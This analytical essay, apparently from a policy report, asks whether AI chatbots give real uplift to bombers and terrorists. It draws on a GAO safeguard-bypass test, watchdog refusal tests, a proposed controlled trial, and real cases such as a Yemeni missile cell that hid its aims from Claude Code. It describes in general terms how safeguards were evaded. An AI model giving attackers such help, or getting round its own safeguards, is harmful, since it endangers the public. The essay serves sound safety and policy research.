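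The checks also found mistakes. In the Associated Press article *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, Mascaro (2026) reported that one plan put roads in the wrong place and that high walls at another site would have made the targets hard to see. An attacker who visited the site would probably notice such errors, but a novice might not notice a mistake in bomb instructions until the device failed.

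At least one of the platforms tested on bombing gave enough information to help someone avoid detection and produce a very large bomb, according to a passage of GAO's report that ABC News quotes. The help with avoiding detection is relevant to the argument that AI adds little, because better bomb-making instructions alone would not help an attacker avoid the police. But an expert reading a plan can judge only whether the advice is sensible, not whether a nervous beginner could follow it for weeks.

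GAO ran the test once per platform. One success shows that an investigator can get a feasible plan from a platform, but not how often. Even if the investigators' approach worked only 22 per cent of the time, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that two attempts would both produce bombing plans (0.22² ≈ 0.05). The results also cannot show which platform is safest, because GAO tested each one on only one scenario. Random assignment prevented GAO from choosing which platform got which scenario, but the test did not compare people with and without a tool, as a controlled trial would.

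### What GAO withheld and how the companies replied

GAO did not reveal which platform produced which plan, and it redacted specific results and details of the models, though it shared its findings with the companies on request. Withholding these details keeps useful information from attackers, but it also prevents outside researchers from repeating the test and customers from comparing the products. The month of the tests is also unclear, since ABC News dates them to April, Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) dates them to May, and GAO gives only the season.

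Anthropic told GAO that it took the finding seriously but could not verify the results. It did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content from an AI system. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models and that Google was still improving them, according to Mascaro. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond to the findings and to the work that remained. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it worked to improve safety with each release. It also said its moderation rules vary by account type, so other users might have had different results.

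Given Google's reply, the results may not apply to current models. But newer models are also more capable, so anyone who got past their safeguards might get a better plan. GAO would have to repeat the test to find out whether the safeguards have improved faster than the models' abilities.

According to Raw Story, the companies also objected that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have turned up the same material. This objection is more serious because repeating the test on newer models would not answer it.

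Hassan expects to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and plans hearings on AI risks. She wants to block the release of models without adequate safeguards and require companies to report illegal activity to the police. GAO investigators bypassed safeguards on all four platforms, which supports her concern about them. The results are less useful for deciding how strict the safeguards for explosives should be, because that depends partly on how much a model adds to what an attacker could find anyway.

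### Hours instead of weeks or months

GAO says in its summary that the information the platforms provided was not new, but that the platforms combined it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". There was no comparison group, so "weeks or months" is a judgement about how long the work would otherwise take. The people using the platforms were investigators, not novices, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

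If that judgement is right, whether the saving counts as uplift under OpenAI's "net new" criterion still depends on how much of the attack the assessor looks at. If planning a bombing used to take six weeks of full-time work (240 hours), a model that cuts it to 12 hours makes that stage 20 times as fast. But OpenAI's wording refers to the cost of the whole outcome. If the attacker also needs eight weeks to gather materials and build the device, the plot shrinks from 14 weeks to a little over eight, a saving of about 40 per cent. An assessor who required a saving of half would therefore count this as uplift if they looked only at planning, but not if they looked at the whole plot.

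Saving time could also change how many attacks take place. The table uses invented weekly rates to show what might happen if a model eliminated almost all of the six weeks of planning.

| What happens during the six weeks without a model | Share of plotters left after six weeks | Increase if a model removes those weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Police discover 1% of plots a week | 94% | 6% |
| Police discover 5% of plots a week | 74% | 36% |
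| 10% of plotters give up each week | 53% | 88% |

The increase applies to the number of people who reach the next stage, where most of them may still fail. Faster planning matters little to the police if planning is mainly reading at home, which they have little chance to notice. They would lose more chances to notice it if planning normally involved repeated visits to a target or conversations with other extremists. The last row concerns people whose anger would have faded before they finished planning. A quick plan could lead them to make an attempt they would otherwise not have made, even though every fact in it was already public.

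This is a real form of uplift, and a test of whether the model's information is new would not detect it. GAO's evidence is weakest for this form, because nobody timed a similar group working without a chatbot.

### Two tests of how readily chatbots help

Two other tests in 2026 covered more systems. In March the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, and CNN published a test of ten chatbots. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and discussed attacks ranging from school shootings to synagogue bombings. Eight of the ten chatbots assisted them in more than half of their responses, for example by advising on targets or weapons, according to AFP's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*.

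Perplexity and Meta AI helped most often. Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half of their responses. The other eight, including ChatGPT and Gemini, usually helped. Character.AI also encouraged violence, which is a separate failure from giving information.

Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, called the risk "entirely preventable" and praised Claude for recognising danger and discouraging harm. The differences between chatbots support his view that developers can make their products refuse more often. But that spring GAO obtained feasible plans from four platforms, including Claude. The two results are compatible because CCDH measured how chatbots usually responded, while GAO's investigators kept working until they had a plan.

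A persistent user can succeed even when a model usually refuses. If a model refused 90 per cent of requests and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because users learn from each refusal and a company may close their account. Still, an average refusal rate is a better measure of how a chatbot responds to an impulsive teenager than of what a patient attacker could get from it.

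Tech Against Terrorism, a monitoring group, put terrorism-related prompts to 27 AI models. A third of the models gave answers that the group considered helpful to terrorist activity, according to *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT). That share is much lower than CCDH's eight out of ten, but the difference does not show that models improved or that one test was too harsh, because the tests used different systems and prompts. CCDH also counted chatbots that helped more than half the time, whereas Tech Against Terrorism counted models whose answers it thought would help a terrorist.

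### Refusal, accuracy and uplift

These tests can measure whether a model refuses, whether its answers are accurate, and whether a person does better with the model than without it. A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on another. A model might answer every question about bombs but get most of them wrong, so its users could do worse than people using a search engine. A model could also give accurate answers that add nothing because the same advice is easy to find. A model that nearly always refuses might still greatly help the few people who get past its safeguards.

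| Test | Refusal | Accuracy | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Safeguards triggered on all four platforms, but one run each gives no rate | Partly checked, through research, surveillance and experts | Not measured |
| CCDH and CNN | The main result, as a share of responses | Not part of the main result | Not measured |
| Tech Against Terrorism | The share of models that gave helpful answers | Covered only by the judgement that answers were helpful | Not measured |
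| Amazon's CBRN study | Not the main question | Specialists rated the model's instruction | Measured for written plans, against a search-only group |

In Amazon's study, expert-level chemical instruction brought no material uplift, so accurate answers alone are not evidence of uplift. GAO's experts may have been right about the quality of the bombing plans, but their test had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the benefit to a novice would be small or large.

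A low refusal rate is a reason to improve a product's safeguards, but a capability threshold depends more on uplift. A developer that responded to GAO's findings only by making its chatbot refuse more often would still not know how dangerous the underlying model was.

### A safe trial of uplift

A trial on explosives could measure uplift without anyone handling materials. Organisers would ask people with no relevant training to write a plan for the same attack and assign them at random to one of four groups:

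| Group | Tools | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | Web search, with AI-generated answers turned off | Shows what people can do without a chatbot |
| Existing AI | Search and the best open-weight model already available | Shows how much AI had already added |
| New model without safeguards | Search and a version that does not refuse | Shows the most the new model might add |
| New model as sold | Search and the version customers get | Shows how much of that help the safeguards prevent |

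Uplift would be the share of people with AI who write a feasible plan minus the share in the search-only group. If 20 per cent of people with search and 30 per cent of people with the new model wrote one, the uplift would be ten percentage points. If people with the older open-weight model reached 28 per cent, the new model would account for only two of those points. The search-only group must have AI-generated answers turned off, because many search engines now display them and the group would otherwise be using AI too.

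The trial would need strict controls, since participants would be thinking about real methods of killing. A government laboratory is the most suitable host. Organisers could vet participants, have them work on monitored computers at a secure site, and keep everything they wrote. Setting the attack in an invented city would avoid producing plans against real places, but the trial could not then measure how much a model helps someone choose a real target. The developer would have to supply the version of the model that does not refuse requests, and organisers would need to tell the police about the trial in advance.

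To test GAO's claim about speed, participants could hand in one draft after 12 hours of work and another after several weeks. If the groups with AI were ahead at 12 hours but the search-only group later caught up, the models would have saved time without improving the final plans. If the gap remained, the models would have enabled some people to do something they otherwise couldn't, which is closer to the intended meaning of "net new".

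Bomb-disposal officers and police specialists would grade the plans stage by stage, as in Amazon's study, without knowing who had used a model. Models have a recognisable writing style, so someone outside the grading panel should first rewrite every plan in a standard form.

It would also help to have some participants plan a vehicle attack. Most adults can already drive, so a model should add very little. If the groups with AI still scored much higher, the graders might be rewarding polished or detailed writing rather than more dangerous plans, and the results for bombs would be suspect too.

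By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 290 people in each group, or about 1,160 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent. For a rise from 20 to 40 per cent, it would need only about 80 in each. Amazon recruited 527 people for its study, so a trial of this kind is practical, though detecting a small effect would require a much larger one.

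Written plans do not show practical skill, so organisers would need to study it separately. Harmless repair tasks would suit this best, since a model might help most when a builder asks why a device does not work.

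## Attackers known to have used AI

Nobody has yet run a trial like that for explosives, but some real attackers have used chatbots, and police, prosecutors and AI companies have published part of what they found. Unlike a laboratory trial, these cases show which attackers use AI and what they use it for. They are much weaker evidence on whether the AI made any difference.

### A dozen plots in Europe and North America

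Three researchers at ICCT published the broadest count for Western countries on 28 October 2026. They looked for terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which someone used generative AI to prepare violence. They excluded people who used AI only to make or spread propaganda.

In their introduction, the researchers count "at least eleven" plots, then say they analyze twelve. The figures are compatible, and a single borderline case could account for the difference, but the researchers don't explain it there. They found about a dozen plots in 22 months, compared with roughly 400 terrorism arrests a year in the EU alone.

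The table lists five cases that show the range of methods. The New Delhi bombing falls outside ICCT's region.

| Case | Method | Reported use of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Explosion in a parked vehicle | Questions about explosives, ammunition and fireworks law | Attacker dead, seven people with minor injuries |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Car bomb | Research on making powerful explosions | Attacker dead, numerous people injured |
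| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Stabbing at a school | Allegedly produced a manifesto and a plan | Three girls stabbed |
| New Delhi, November 2025 | Bombing at the Red Fort | Research on bomb-making | Deadly |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Planned attack on a school | Alleged help with planning | Police arrested a teenager |

The Irish Examiner reported the Finnish case, in which the attacker was 16. In the New Delhi case, Tech Against Terrorism concluded that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT, according to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026). The cell may have asked ChatGPT about bombs without using its answers to build one, so even this case does not establish that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

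Attackers carried out four of the five plots, but this doesn't show how often such plots succeed, because completed attacks get far more attention than arrests. DW reported that specialists at Militant Wire, a publication on extremism, saw a notable rise during 2025 in attackers using AI to plan and prepare. Part of the rise may reflect the spread of chatbots. If 30 per cent of adults used chatbots for everyday research, about 30 of every 100 attackers would have used them too, even if the chatbots had helped none of them. Detectives also now know to look for chatbot use, so they may be finding it more often.

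### Las Vegas

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a decorated US Army Green Beret, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. The explosion barely damaged the hotel. He left notes calling it a stunt and a "wake up call" for the country, so whether it was terrorism depends on the definition.

Police found that the man who exploded a Cybertruck in Las Vegas had asked ChatGPT about explosives, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to Michigan Public's *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning*. The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of AI a "game-changer" and said he knew of no earlier case in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device. OpenAI told ABC News (2025) that ChatGPT had given information already public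 on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but the attacker's questions support the claim. A search engine can find a state's fireworks law or a manufacturer's figures for ammunition, and the attacker, an experienced special forces soldier, was far from a novice. Nearly a week later, officials were still unsure what had set off the explosion and thought the gunshot might have done it. Ordinary search would almost certainly have been enough. McMahill's term "game-changer" better describes the change for detectives, who gained a new kind of record to examine, than any change in what a bomber could do.

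### Palm Springs

The bombing in Palm Springs, California, was far more powerful. On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, who believed that people should not be born without their consent, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic and destroyed the building. An FBI official said it was possibly the largest bombing scene ever in the region, but only Bartkus died.

Almost four months before the attack, Bartkus used an AI chat application, which the department did not name, to research how to make powerful explosions with particular chemicals, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges*. Three days later, an associate, Daniel Park, arrived for a two-week stay. Prosecutors alleged that Park had shipped Bartkus large quantities of precursor chemicals, that the two men ran experiments in a garage, and that Park paid for more chemicals days before the attack.

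On that account, a human accomplice supplied Bartkus with materials and joined in the practical work. The account mentions the chatbot only for finding instructions, and Bartkus may not have needed it even for that. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Washington man supplied chemicals used in Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing* reports that investigators found a recipe at Park's home that resembled the one for the 1995 Oklahoma City bomb. Unless Park also got it from a chatbot, the two men had access to a source of instructions other than AI.

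The chatbot research may not have concerned the bomb that went off. According to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025), the criminal complaint said investigators could not conclusively establish that the mixture contained the chemical they suspected.

A search engine would probably have answered the question that prosecutors described. They gave the subject of Bartkus's research but not the chatbot's replies. If he had gone back to the chatbot when an experiment failed, its replies could have guided him in a way that a search engine can't. The Justice Department's announcement mentions no such exchange.

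### What former Boko Haram members said

The best evidence of an armed group using AI comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026, but Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024. The AI use the former members described was mainly from 2024, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

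The former members said that both main factions had set up AI units, which ASIS International puts at between five and 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they passed questions to commanders or to the unit, whose members consulted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI or DeepSeek and sent back the answers. Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State had trained selected commanders from about 2023, in one case gathering 30 to 50 people. They had also supplied laptops and paid subscriptions.

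One man said the group's bombs became stronger after they used AI for advice on the ingredients. A former fighter recalled sending 200 men into an attack and losing 60. He said he later learned with AI's help that 20 men were sometimes enough. Others described using AI to identify captured weapons, improve armed drones and review failed attacks. Some were open to the idea of mass-casualty weapons, but all the uses they described were conventional.

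After trenches around a Nigerian base stopped an assault on motorcycles, the attackers' commanders reportedly asked a chatbot how riders might jump the trenches. Eighteen fighters died while practising and eight mastered the jump, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. Even with advice, the riders still had to acquire the practical skill that Kenney thought documents could not supply, through training that few lone attackers could or would undertake. The database's editors tentatively match the story to a press report of an assault in November 2024. That report supports the account of the assault, but not the claim about the chatbot.

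Juelich's study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and HSToday adds that the study does not claim AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS International nevertheless interprets the findings as evidence of uplift, and quotes a passage about several improvements combining to enable "complex operations, such as coordinated multi-site drone attacks". The interviews can't support a causal claim that strong. Juelich says that jihadist groups shared knowledge of AI through the same channels they had long used to share weapons and drone skills. A visiting expert who taught commanders to use a chatbot could also have taught them to build a better bomb, and a former member might wrongly attribute the improvement to AI.

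Self-report has other weaknesses. The 27 had all left the group and agreed to talk, and they were recalling events from a year or more before. Because the factions restricted access tightly, some may have been repeating what they heard from the AI unit. A former commander might exaggerate the technology to sound important, or to play down his own part in the bombings. Chat logs would settle much of this by showing what the group asked and whether the answers were any good.

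Still, the accounts deserve weight. Juelich had studied the group for almost a decade and interviewed people about twice each on average, which gave her a chance to catch inconsistencies. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, said the interviews supported what his own work had begun to uncover, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Members of rival factions also seem unlikely to have independently invented training sessions, subscriptions and rules about who could use the laptops. There is therefore much better evidence that the factions used AI in an organised way than there is for how much effect it had.

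The interviews also do not fully support ICCT's statement that the research demonstrates how easily terrorist groups can bypass all the guardrails on chatbots. The former members called refusals manageable, but they also described having trained specialists, several accounts and outside experts to consult when a system refused. A lone attacker has none of these. AI companies say their safeguards have improved considerably since 2024, and the study did not test the latest ones. But when Tech Against Terrorism used prompts drawn from real terrorism cases, models refused only 57 per cent of the time.

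Even a small effect from AI would matter in a war of this size. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people since the early 2000s, or very roughly 2,000 a year. If AI raised that by 3 per cent, about 60 more people would die each year, slightly more than terrorism killed in the West in 2025. Western capability tests built around an untrained individual would not detect this effect, because these users already know how to make bombs.

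### The missile programme in Yemen

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a case for which it had the logs. A cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Its members used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write guidance software in place of human engineers. They ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code.

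Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests, partly because the cell's members hid what the software was for. They then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours they were asking Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence that they had fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts and shared information with governments and companies, but the cell had already built simulation tools that run offline without Claude.

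Claude's help may have been useful even though the launch failed, because a rocket can fail for mechanical reasons and Anthropic says it could see only part of the programme. Across its weapons development cases, Anthropic found people who already had the expertise and the hardware, unlike a novice with a chatbot. Claude saved the Yemeni cell labour by letting a few people do software work that would otherwise have needed more engineers. That saving could in principle count as a change in cost under OpenAI's "net new" criterion, but nobody has published an estimate of how many engineers or months Claude saved.

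The cell's return to Claude after the launch is also the clearest real example of the coaching Hadley worried about. It is not known whether Claude's diagnosis was correct.

The same disclosure described a small team, probably freelancers in Russia, that used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. The drones could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team began in mid-May 2026 and had progressed to running simulations and loading code onto real circuit boards. They claimed to have state funding, which Anthropic could not verify. If the software had worked, it would have removed much of the need for pilots.

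None of the conventional weapons cases involved Anthropic's most capable classes of model. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said models had got better over the past year at improving drone and missile software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Livelsberger had the models of 2024, and Boko Haram mostly did too, so old cases are a poor guide to what the next attacker could get from AI.

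### The attackers and plots that nobody counts

To show uplift, an investigator would have to establish what the attacker would have done without the chatbot. Records on seized phones and computers can help. If the attacker's search history contains the same information from a few days earlier, the chatbot added little. If an explosive device failed, the attacker described the fault to a chatbot and the next version worked, the chatbot probably added a lot. The public accounts of the Las Vegas and Palm Springs attacks include the attackers' questions to chatbots, but not their earlier searches or the results of any tests before and after.

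The record also leaves out some attackers who used AI, and people who gave up after a chatbot refused to help them. Someone who runs a downloaded model and wipes the computer may never be identified as an AI user, however much the model helped. Suppose 200 people ask a chatbot for help with a bomb, safeguards turn away 180 of them, and 150 of those abandon the idea. If two of the 20 who got answers go on to attack, the public will learn that a chatbot helped two attackers but won't learn about the 150 people who stopped, so the safeguards would look useless even though they had prevented most of the danger.

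It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether monitoring prevents attacks. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before the shooting, and the public learned of the ban only because the attack took place. If the attacker had given up, the ban would have looked like any other, and no outsider could have known whether it had prevented an attack.

These gaps bias the count in opposite directions, so the small number of known cases is neither reassuring nor alarming by itself. AI companies are in the best position to narrow the gaps because they can see requests that never led to an attack. So far they have mostly published accounts of individual cases. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were the most notable and novel it had found, not because they were typical, so researchers can use them to study methods but not to estimate a rate. Researchers would have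 a first measure of attempts as well as attacks if companies published a yearly count of accounts banned for seeking help with explosives, along with how many were referred to the police and how many had owners who later faced charges.
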